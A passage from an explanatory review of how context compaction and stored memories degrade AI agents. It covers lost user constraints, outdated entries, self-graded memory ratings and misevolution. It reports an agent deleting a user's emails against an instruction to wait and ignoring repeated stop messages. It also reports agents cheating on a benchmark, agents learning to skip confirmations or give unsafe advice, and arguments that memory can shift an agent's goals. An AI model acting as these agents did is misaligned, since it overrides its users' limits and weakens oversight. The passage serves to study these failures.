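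Du calls the cumulative effect of repeated summarization "summarization drift". After enough passes, the agent has a generic version of its history that works for ordinary cases but fails on unusual ones, which are the only cases where an approval limit matters.

A summary can also lose a detail because of its position in the text. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks one fact, a user's loyalty to a skincare brand, through a growing summary that the model GPT-6 Luna rewrote after each session. In session 8 the fact was at word 136 of 340, and by session 30 it had moved to word 1,164 of 1,255. From session 31 to session 35, every rewrite exceeded its word budget, and the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end. After that, the summary no longer mentioned the brand. By session 50 its only remaining line about skincare concerned the user's niece. This is a single case, but it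 shows that a fact can disappear without any model rating it unimportant.

### How much repeated summarising removes

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured losses over as many as 30 successive summaries. It used ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The opening message tells the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write its own implementation. After the first compaction, the agent can see these rules only if its own summary restates them. The prompt for the summary explicitly asks for constraints that should persist.

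An LLM judge checked how many of the three rules the summaries had lost. The average was 0.92 in the first summary, 1.93 by the tenth, 2.41 by the fifteenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

If every summary had lost the same share of the surviving rules as the first did, about 2.9 of the three rules would have been lost by the tenth. The actual loss was slower, probably because the models differ. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. GPT-5.3-Codex left out all three rules in 80 per cent of its summaries, while Opus never did. The number of compactions per run also differed between models, so the models that lose more rules may be over-represented among the late summaries, which could explain part of the rise in omissions. Even so, it is hard to doubt the mechanism that Salle and colleagues describe, in which each summary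 draws on earlier ones and nothing restores a lost rule.

In these runs, the agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the data don't support the idea that they cheated because they lost the rules. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to drop the rules, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to write it into its summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report higher loss rates in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They studied side constraints, their term for standing instructions about how to do a task, such as showing a draft before sending any email. They wrote 15 of these and placed each in 50 long histories for each of three kinds of work (chat, tool use and research). Most tests used histories of about 100,000 tokens. After one compaction, an average of 17 per cent of the constraints survived.

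The loss also changed the model's behaviour. Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to choose between two answers, only one of which followed the constraint. After compaction, it chose correctly about 54 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the constraint back after the summary, that rose to between 94 and 98 per cent, so the model could usually follow the constraint when it was present.

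Summaries retained more constraints in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction in 44 sessions with coding agents, and found 81 per cent of them in the next summary (about 75 per cent with a judge from another model family). Several differences could explain the gap between 17 and 81 per cent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested mostly open-weight models as summarisers, and usually put the constraint in the first message, followed by material that often had nothing to do with it. Users in real sessions tend to give instructions about the work at hand. Length also matters. On the tool-use histories, retention was around 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew.

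The average of 81 per cent also covers large differences between kinds of instruction. Summaries lost 6.2 per cent of statements about what to build, 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that constraints on process survived least often. Salle and colleagues think a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition even if it then does the task wrongly. The agent can also recover a description of the product from files it has already written, whereas "don't pay until I confirm" may exist only in the conversation.

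A rival explanation is that agents follow prohibitions less well in any long conversation, with or without compaction, because their attention is spread thinly over a long text. *Governance Decay* (2026), another study of constraints lost in compaction, cites Gamage (2026) for this view. It may well account for some failures, but not for rules missing from the text of a summary, which both of the larger studies checked for directly.

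Researchers also disagree about whether the rewriting itself is to blame. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that it is, because a method that replaces old tool results with placeholders solved as many programming tasks as LLM summaries did. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original task prompt in the window, so neither could have lost the rules in it. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, two methods that shorten text without paraphrasing it did worst. One kept only the five most recent turns, and the other deleted words that a small model judged dispensable. Both retained almost none of the constraints in the first message, so an agent can lose rules even when nothing is paraphrased.

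Rewriting can also fail in its own way, as in the first row of changes in the invoice example. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment on "authority collapse", in which a memory system merges entries and keeps a claim but drops the limits its source placed on its use. The stored claim then looks more authoritative than the original. A clerk's guess about freight could become company policy this way. The experimenters found authority collapse in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model they tried.

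### The email agent that lost an instruction

The best-known case of such a loss happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to review her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. The agent then deleted and archived hundreds of emails.

In a quote on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue explains that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue had given the instruction in the chat. OpenClaw also has a file called MEMORY.md whose contents survive compaction, but the agent wrote the rule there only after the damage.

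This account is plausible but unconfirmed. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet couldn't independently verify what happened to the inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

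The agent's own statement seems to contradict Yue's. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, because her question repeated the instruction and a model can agree with whatever is in its prompt. The screenshots are harder to reconcile with her account, because they show that she told the agent to stop three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., and it carried on. Losing an earlier message in compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored these later ones.

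Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a controlled version of the incident. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction, and when its context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. They then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. They ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random starts with five wordings of that message.

None of the 100 sessions contained a deletion before compaction, and 30 did afterwards. The instruction survived in 25 sessions. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8 per cent). Losing the instruction therefore made an unapproved deletion much more likely, but most agents that lost it still deleted nothing.

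Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summary and the mailbox were the same in both conditions, so something besides the missing instruction must have caused the remaining deletions. In the paper's example session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that reads this summary and then a reminder to wait has two conflicting instructions, and the wrong one appears to be its task.

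### Entries that stop being true

An agent can avoid losing details in rewrites by keeping every entry as it first wrote it. This preserves the 50-euro limit, but it also leaves the old limit in the store after the finance manager has changed it.

Similarity search doesn't solve this, because an old entry and its replacement are usually about the same thing in nearly the same words. A query about the approval limit matches "the limit is 100,000" just as well as "the limit is 50,000 from 15 October". The search may return only the old entry, or it may return both and leave the model to work out which applies. Dates would help the model choose, but summaries tend to leave them out.

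*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a test in which facts changed over time. Once earlier facts had reversed, memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory. Stores that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate, which suggests that the outdated entries caused the problem, not memory itself. The paper summarises this result in only one sentence, which makes it better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

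An outdated memory can be worse than none, because the agent has what looks like an answer and no reason to check it. An outdated note about the packaging supplier can keep an agent from asking the clerk or opening the current approval table, which it would have to do without the note.

Removing contradicted entries works only when the newer fact reaches the store. If the firm publishes a new approval table and the agent never reads it, the store's only entry about the limit is now false. The system cannot detect this from the store alone, because no other entry contradicts it.

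The age of an entry is also a poor guide. Lam and colleagues describe a forgetting rule that lowers an entry's weight the longer it has been since the agent last retrieved it successfully. Such a rule would clear out notes that nobody needs, but how often an agent uses an entry doesn't show whether the entry is true. An agent that consults the outdated limit every morning keeps that entry's weight high, while a correct instruction about the yearly audit loses weight between audits.

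### Rules that return after deletion

Suppose someone notices that the invoice agent has been working with the third summary and deletes the rule that told it to accept any freight difference. The store still holds records of a dozen invoices the agent posted under that rule, each ending with a completed payment and no complaint. When the system next extracts lessons from its records, it may infer that the packaging supplier's freight differences are acceptable.

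Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term "error reproduction" for a process in which a flawed rule shapes a run, the record of that run enters the store, and the system derives from that record a new rule containing the old mistake. They distinguish it from propagation, in which the agent retrieves and uses an existing error, which then affects its later behaviour.

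Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied how errors spread through "experience-following", an agent's tendency to repeat what a retrieved record of a similar task shows, so that a bad record leads to a bad run. Deleting the record would stop the agent from copying it directly. Error reproduction is harder to stop because the mistake passes into a new entry, and someone who deletes the first entry has no reason to look for the second. The poisoned entries in MemoryDojo that survived in later notes behaved similarly, but there the original error came from an attacker.

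Wang, Panaganti and Zhou give a simple formula for the probability that a faulty rule leads to another when the system derives a new rule. Let $q$ be the chance that the system works from records made while a faulty rule was in the context window, $\alpha$ the chance that it then produces a faulty rule, and $\eta$ the chance that it saves the result. The chance of all three is $q\alpha\eta$. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one derivation in ten would store a faulty rule descended from an earlier one. The formula shows which steps a developer could block. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that errors multiply from round to round.

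Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, sets $\eta$ to zero. The agent stores trajectories and their outcomes but never the rules it infers from them. Before each task, it retrieves records of similar tasks and either uses them as they are or has an LLM turn them into advice. The advice can be a list of actions to imitate, a general strategy, or a warning about the mistakes in failed runs. The agent discards the advice after the task.

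To choose among these four modes, the agent looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and selects the mode $\mu$ with the highest value of:

$$\hat r(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{\max(n_\mu,1)}}$$

$\hat r(\mu)$ is the mode's average reward on those tasks, with more weight on similar and recent ones. A success counts as 1, minus a small penalty if the mode needed an extra LLM call. $N$ is the number of past tasks retrieved, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used this mode, and $c$ is a constant set to 0.5. The second term favours modes the agent has rarely tried. In the paper's worked example, the mode that warns against mistakes has an average reward of 0.65 and was used on two of ten similar tasks, so its score is 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, the highest of the four.

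Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared this with three other memory designs. Trajectory memory retrieves stored records, abstraction memory retrieves stored rules and skills, and joint memory retrieves both. They used three open-weight models and tasks from ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), WebShop (finding products that fit a description) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on unseen tasks (134 in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld). They repeated everything with three random seeds.

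The table gives the average percentage of these held-out tasks that agents completed after the tenth round. ReAct is an agent that keeps no memory between tasks, and Reflexion is an older method in which the agent writes comments on its own failures.

| Model and benchmark | ReAct | Reflexion | Trajectory | Abstraction | Joint | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
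| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
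| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine rows and averaged 59.9 per cent, against 53.5 for trajectory memory, 49.3 for joint memory and 49.0 for abstraction memory. With Gemma, Reflexion did slightly better on ALFWorld and joint memory did better on ScienceWorld. Both gaps amount to about one task in a test set, but so does Anti-Persistence's lead over Reflexion and trajectory memory with Llama on WebShop. Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 LLM calls per task across the nine rows, only slightly fewer than the 9.5 for trajectory memory.

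The paper's title claims more than its table supports. The three designs that store records, rules or both beat the agent without memory in 26 of 27 comparisons. The exception is the design that stores both, run with Llama on ScienceWorld, where agents made only 1.15 calls per task on average. This is consistent with agents ending their runs too soon, though the researchers didn't establish the cause. The table does show that adding stored rules to stored records lowered success in seven of the nine rows.

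The most direct test of storing rules compared Anti-Persistence as designed with an otherwise identical version that saved its advice for later tasks. Saving the advice lowered the success rate in all four settings tested. With Llama on ALFWorld, it fell from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent, below the agent without memory. With Qwen, the stronger agent, it fell only from 96.0 to 92.7 per cent on the same benchmark.

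Even so, the saved advice may not have been mistaken. Advice that suits one task can mislead on another, and it takes up room in the context window that records could have used. In a smaller experiment with Qwen on WebShop, GPT-5.5 vetted each new skill before it entered the store. Vetting raised the success rate of abstraction memory from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent, but adding the vetted skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. The paper gives no measure of uncertainty for these figures.

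Discarding advice can also make an agent perform worse. In a test on 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Qwen completed 23 per cent with no skills, 40 per cent (about five more tasks) with correct skills written in advance, and 20 per cent (about one fewer) with deliberately wrong ones. If a firm's approval rules are correct and stable, an agent that has to work them out again for every invoice wastes effort and risks getting them wrong each time.

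### Why the evidence for error reproduction is associative

None of those comparisons tests whether a deleted mistake returns. For that, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou looked at the ancestry of stored rules. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. They counted a rule as the parent of another if it had been in the context window during a run from which the system derived the newer one. Then they compared two rates:

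$$\hat\alpha_{\text{emp}} = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{a flagged parent}), \qquad \hat\alpha_0 = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{no flagged parent})$$

In most of the six settings examined, rules were more likely to be flagged if their parent was flagged. The largest gap, with Llama on ALFWorld, was 55 percentage points.

Error reproduction would produce that pattern, but so would difficult tasks. Suppose that one kind of household task is very hard. Agents retrieve the rules about it mainly when they face it, and they usually fail, so those rules get flagged whether or not they are wrong. New rules about the same kind of task come from those same runs and get flagged for the same reason, even if they inherit no error from the parent rules.

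The evidence has other gaps. A rule may have been in the context window without affecting the run. Nobody compared the wording of parent and child rules to see whether the same mistake reappeared. The group without a flagged parent includes rules whose parents had too little data for a label. Group sizes are missing, and the totals hadn't been checked against the original logs. The paper rightly calls the result an association. A stronger test would plant a rule known to be wrong, let the agent work with it, delete it, and check whether the same rule reappears in what the system writes next. Matching runs that never contained the rule would serve as controls.

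Anti-Persistence wouldn't necessarily pass such a test. The audit above would find nothing, because Anti-Persistence stores no rules that could have a flagged parent. But its temporary advice still affects runs, and the agent keeps the records of those runs. If the invoice agent pays the 400-euro difference once on bad advice, the payment stays in its records as a success, and the agent could later use it as an example.

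This also depends on who judges whether the agent succeeded. In the three benchmarks, the environment reports whether the agent completed the task, so the outcomes that guide the choice of mode are reliable. A deployed agent often has to judge its own results, and overrating them would lead it to repeat its mistakes.

### Can memory change what an agent pursues?

The failures described so far make an agent's information worse but leave its purpose unchanged. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory can also affect the purpose. Developers check a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals they intended, before they release it. Herd argues that if an agent built on that model learns from its work, its goals may gradually move away from the ones they checked. This could happen through stored text that the agent retrieves later,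 or through further training on what it has learned.

Herd argues that developers have a strong commercial reason to let agents learn on the job, because an employee who could form no new memories would be of limited value. Most of what an agent learns will be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in. But an agent's beliefs also determine how its goals apply. In Herd's example, an agent whose goal is to be helpful and harmless to people reasons that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and stores that conclusion. The goal now requires different actions, even though its wording hasn't changed. Herd compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

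Herd doubts that developers can cleanly block such beliefs while allowing the useful ones, because both arise from the same process of solving problems and remembering the answers. In his view, an agent that reflects on its values might make them more coherent, and the outcome could be better or worse than the starting point. He also thinks existing work on aligning the underlying model remains useful, since the model is still at the centre of the agent.

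He acknowledged that his evidence was thin. It was mainly anecdotes about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware, possibly helped by a memory feature, and about models that made radical statements after talking to one another at length. When he wrote in April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Agents that decide what to save are now ordinary products, so the question is less speculative.

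Experiments since then support the early steps of the argument. The false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues placed in the store changed what agents did on related tasks, with no change to the model. The inbox experiment shows that an agent can break a limit it had respected because one sentence disappeared from its context. The agent still had the goal of tidying the inbox but had lost the restriction that made this acceptable to the user, who lost emails as a result. The cause affects the remedy, because restoring a lost instruction is easier than detecting that an agent has come to interpret its instructions differently.

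Neither the studies of compaction nor those of stored rules tested the later steps, in which an agent reflecting on its own experience forms a belief that changes how it interprets its goals, and such changes become stable. Herd proposed testing this by giving a model one of the available memory systems, letting it act for a long time in a simple text world, and tracking what it comes to believe. This wouldn't require especially capable agents.

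## How scores stored in memory reward mistakes

When an agent favours past cases with high stored scores, it can treat a mistake as an example to follow if that mistake was scored too highly. If the invoice agent marked its 400-euro overpayment as a success, for instance, it could use that payment as a guide for later ones.

### Why a stored rating acts as a reward

*Memento* (2025), a paper on agents that learn from past cases, represents each case as $c_i = (s_i, a_i, r_i)$: the situation, the action the agent took and the reward. For a new situation $s$, a retrieval policy $\mu$ gives every case in the memory store $M$ a probability of selection, and the LLM then acts with the selected case in its context window. The overall chance that the agent takes action $a$ is:

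$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

Ordinary training changes the second factor, the model, while Memento keeps the model fixed and learns $\mu$. If retrieval favours cases with high ratings, the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did in those cases, just as a training reward makes rewarded actions more likely.

*TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that gives each new entry a rating of 0.5 and updates it with use. After every task, an LLM judges how much each retrieved entry contributed. The system then moves the entry's rating towards 1 if the task succeeded and towards 0 if it failed. A new entry that gets full credit for one success rises to 0.6.

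Deployed agents rarely have correct answers to check their work against, so the agent itself or another LLM usually rates the work based only on whether it looks right.

### The Echo Gap

Asadolahi and colleagues use the name "Echo Gap" for a loop in which an agent overrates its wrong entries and reuses the most overrated ones most often. For entry $i$, let $r_i$ be the agent's own grade and $U_i$ the entry's true usefulness, which researchers can measure afterwards but the agent can't access. The bias is $b_i = r_i - U_i$. The 400-euro payment has a grade of 1 and a usefulness of 0, so its bias is 1.

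The Echo Gap has two conditions. The agent must overrate its wrong entries on average, and among those entries, the bias must rise with $n_i$, the number of times the agent reuses the entry:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_i \mid U_i = 0] > 0, \qquad \text{Cov}(b_i, n_i \mid U_i = 0) > 0$$

With grades between 0 and 1, a wrong entry can't have a negative bias, so any agent that sometimes approves its own mistakes meets the first condition. How often it approves them is more useful to know. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31 per cent of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 per cent. The method for establishing the true answers wasn't the same for every model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

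The second condition follows almost automatically when a store ranks entries by rating, because an inflated rating then gets a wrong entry retrieved. Asadolahi and colleagues found the association in stores of this kind. When a store searches only for similar tasks, the rating doesn't affect which entries come back, so any harm has to come from the model relying more on an entry marked as a success.

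### How an inflated rating gains influence

Their first theorem covers both routes. It defines an entry's influence as its chance of retrieval multiplied by the trust the agent places in it, and compares an honest store with an inflated one. Right entries are rated 1 in both stores. Wrong entries are rated 0 in the honest store and $b$ in the inflated one.

For the retrieval route, the store picks entries with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the rating. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the store prefers high ratings, and a lower $T$ means a stronger preference. With $W$ wrong entries and $R$ right ones, the wrong entries' share of retrieval is:

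$$\frac{W e^{b/T}}{W e^{b/T} + R e^{1/T}}$$

Take 20 wrong entries and 80 right ones, with $T = 0.5$. In the honest store, where $b = 0$, the share is:

$$\frac{20}{20 + 80e^{2}} \approx \frac{20}{611.1} \approx 3.3\%$$

If the agent rates its wrong entries at 0.8, it becomes:

$$\frac{20e^{1.6}}{20e^{1.6} + 80e^{2}} \approx \frac{99.1}{690.2} \approx 14.4\%$$

Inflation has multiplied the wrong entries' share by about 4.4. The theorem's upper limit for this factor is $e^{b/T}$, about 4.95 here, and the factor approaches that limit as wrong entries become rarer.

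At $T = 0.2$, the same inflation multiplies the wrong entries' share of retrievals by about 50, but only from 0.17 to 8.4 per cent, because retrieval still favours the right entries. If the agent rates every wrong entry at 1, their share is 20 per cent at any temperature, the same as their share of the store. In this model, inflation can cancel the benefit of ratings but can't make retrieval worse than a random pick. Real graders also mark some right answers as wrong, and an agent that does this enough could retrieve its mistakes more often than a random pick would.

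If an agent trusts highly rated entries more, inflated ratings give wrong entries more influence even when retrieval ignores ratings. Let $\tau(Q)$ be the weight the agent gives to a retrieved entry with rating $Q$. Raising a wrong entry's rating from 0 to $b$ multiplies its influence by $\tau(b)/\tau(0)$. If an agent followed 10 per cent of the entries marked as failures and 40 per cent of those marked as successes, marking a wrong entry as a success would make it four times as influential. When ratings affect both retrieval and trust, the two factors multiply.

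### Why a stronger judge may not help

Rescaling the ratings can't fix the problem. If the agent gave both a correct payment and the 400-euro mistake a rating of 1, any rule that uses only the rating will treat them alike. Correcting the mistake's rating without changing the other requires new evidence about each entry.

A second LLM could regrade the store, but it may make the same mistakes. If both models treat every freight charge as legitimate, both will approve the 400-euro payment. Let $V_i$ be the second judge's score and $\nu_i = V_i - U_i$ its error. The Error-Independence Assumption of Asadolahi and colleagues requires $V$ to correlate strongly with $U$, and $\nu$ only weakly with the agent's bias $b$. A more accurate judge can still fail the second requirement.

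Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine LLM judges. The number of independent votes such a panel is worth is:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Asadolahi and colleagues compared several judges on 300 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to factual questions. The agent had approved 144 of them, and only 15 of those were right. They then used each judge's scores to lower the ratings of suspect entries. Before any correction, the ratings correlated with the truth at 0.22.

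| Judge | Its errors' correlation with the agent's bias | Its scores' correlation with the truth | Ratings' correlation with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Same model, told to find fault | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
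| Check against retrieved documents | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Checking the answers against outside documents worked far better than asking another model. This supports the practical advice to look for a different kind of evidence, but it supports the theory less strongly, because the judges' accuracy alone would have predicted most of the pattern in the table. The document check had unusually independent errors, but it was also much more accurate than any other judge. The model that answered again had the most independent errors of all, yet it improved the ratings only a little.

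Asadolahi and colleagues also call their assumption a necessary condition for correcting inflation, on the strength of a short derivation. It splits the judge's error into a part that copies the agent's bias and an unrelated part, $\nu = \beta b + \eta$. If the correction moves each rating towards $V$ by the best possible amount, it reduces the variance of the bias by:

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b)^2}{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(\eta)}$$

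When both variances are 1, a judge that copies none of the bias ($\beta = 0$) removes half of it, and one that copies half ($\beta = 0.5$) removes a fifth. Under the formula, a judge removes nothing only if it copies the whole bias or exaggerates it ($\beta \ge 1$). A judge that shares some of the agent's blind spots can therefore still help, though less than one that shares none. GPT-5.4, for example, helped slightly in the table.

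### LUCID's three checks

LUCID, the correction method that Asadolahi and colleagues propose, relies on checks that need no answer key. They tested it on BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions about a database by writing SQL queries. The agent first retrieves the four most similar past questions and the grades it gave its own work on them. It then makes a plan, writes a query, grades its work as right or wrong, and saves the case.

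LUCID runs each query twice and looks for three warning signs:

1. The query returns an error, takes longer than 30 seconds or gives different results on the two runs.
2. It runs but returns nothing, or only empty values, although the question expects an answer.
3. It filters on a name or similar text that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another case.

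If LUCID finds a sign, it changes the stored grade from 1 to 0. The rest of the case stays in memory unchanged, so the agent can still retrieve it, now marked as a failure.

Such checks miss many mistakes, because a wrong query often runs smoothly. They can still help if most of the cases they flag are wrong. Let $g$ be the average gain from marking down a wrong case and $h$ the average loss from marking down a right one. The correction pays off when the share of flagged cases that are wrong exceeds:

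$$\rho^* = \frac{h}{g + h}$$

If gain and loss are equal, this threshold is 0.5. On BIRD, 90 per cent of the flagged cases were wrong, compared with about 46 per cent of all cases.

The researchers ran the full development set of 1,534 questions in two random orders, which they call seeds. The agent without memory used the same planner and query writer, and its result doesn't depend on the order of the questions.

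| Agent | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

LUCID's average gain over self-graded memory is about 44 questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain excludes zero in both seeds (0.2 to 3.6 points in seed 0 and 2.1 to 5.6 in seed 1). But LUCID's own results differ by 2.4 points between seeds, nearly as much as the average gain, and two seeds on one benchmark aren't enough to tell how large the gain would be elsewhere. SQL also suits this method unusually well because a program can easily rerun a stored query, whereas an invoice agent can't pay a supplier twice to check whether the result is the same.

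The agent with memory answered about 25 more questions correctly than the agent without it, even though it had approved 76 per cent of its own wrong queries. This advantage is small, but it suggests that a self-graded memory can do more good than harm.

### Whether the errors compound

Asadolahi and colleagues go further and argue that wrong entries breed more wrong entries. In their model, $p$ is the share of approved entries that are wrong, and the agent's error rate rises with it, $e = e_0 + \kappa p$. If the agent approves wrong work with probability $\ell$ and right work with probability $s$, the wrong share among newly approved entries is:

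$$q = \frac{e\ell}{e\ell + (1-e)s}$$

From the BIRD runs, they estimated $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$. With these values, the model predicts that the corrupt share of the store settles at $p = 0.45$, close to the actual share of 0.42. Without feedback ($\kappa = 0$), it predicts 0.28. They conclude that the loop made the store about 1.6 times as corrupt as one round of grading would have.

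The match doesn't show that, because the formula gives the observed figure without any assumption about feedback. The agent with self-graded memory got 46 per cent of the questions wrong, and putting $e = 0.46$ into the formula gives 0.42. The agent without memory got 47.6 per cent wrong, and grading its work with the same leniency would give 0.43. The figure of 0.28 is low because it uses the error rate for questions where the agent had retrieved only sound entries, and those questions may have been easier.

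Results on individual questions give better evidence that bad entries do harm. The agent got 32 per cent of questions wrong when none of the entries it retrieved was a wrong one marked as right, and 61 per cent when all of them were. The error rate rose for simple, moderate and challenging questions. But similar questions may concern the same confusing database, which could cause both the old errors and the new ones. LUCID's gain is harder to attribute to the databases, because the two agents differed only in their stored grades.

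### When an accurate score rewards the wrong thing

An accurate rating can also teach an agent bad habits if it measures too little. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise as an agent learns from its own work. One of its experiments simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every tenth round. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The rating accurately reflected the customer's satisfaction but left out the cost to the firm.

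They also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other models never responded unsafely without the history. With it, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8 per cent. Telling the agent to treat memories only as references lowered the rate to 51.4 per cent. In one medical case, the agent had learned from the history that reassurance got good feedback, and it advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Because the researchers built these histories to contain a tempting shortcut, the rate measures how readily models follow one, but not how often ordinary work produces one.

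Memories from ordinary work weakened safety too. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it had any memory. After three rounds of solving software problems, with its own advice from those rounds in the context window, it refused 54.4 per cent. The baseline agent had no memory text, so the comparison can't show whether the advice itself caused the drop or whether any long text about solving coding problems would have had a similar effect.

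Cheng and colleagues trace the problem to a common rule for what to save. The store keeps a strategy $s$ for task $q$ if the task reward exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(q, s) \mid r_{\text{task}} > \delta\}$$

This rule sets a minimum for success but not for safety. If the invoice agent skips the finance manager's confirmation and the payment goes through, it saves the shortcut just as it would save the proper procedure. It may even choose the shortcut over the proper procedure, since it finishes more invoices that way.

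To test this, they gave agents harmless tasks and accurate feedback on whether each answer was correct. They then froze the memory and tested the agents on safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness. After a set of tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2's share of acceptable responses fell from 75.8 to 58.1 per cent with one memory method, ReasoningBank, while Qwen3-32B's barely changed with the same method (77.5 to 76.2 per cent). After science tasks, GPT-5.2's share rose from 71.4 to 78.2 per cent with another memory method. Cheng and colleagues describe this as drift that depends on the field. Their mathematics includes a worst-case limit in which unsafe shortcuts fill the whole memory, but they did not observe this. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a later benchmark, widens the tests to 36 kinds of risk in seven fields.

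### The case for self-graded memory

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known argument for letting agents learn from their own grades. An LLM judge labels each run a success or a failure without an answer key. The agent then writes short lessons from the run and retrieves them for similar tasks. Successful runs yield strategies to repeat, and failed runs yield pitfalls to avoid.

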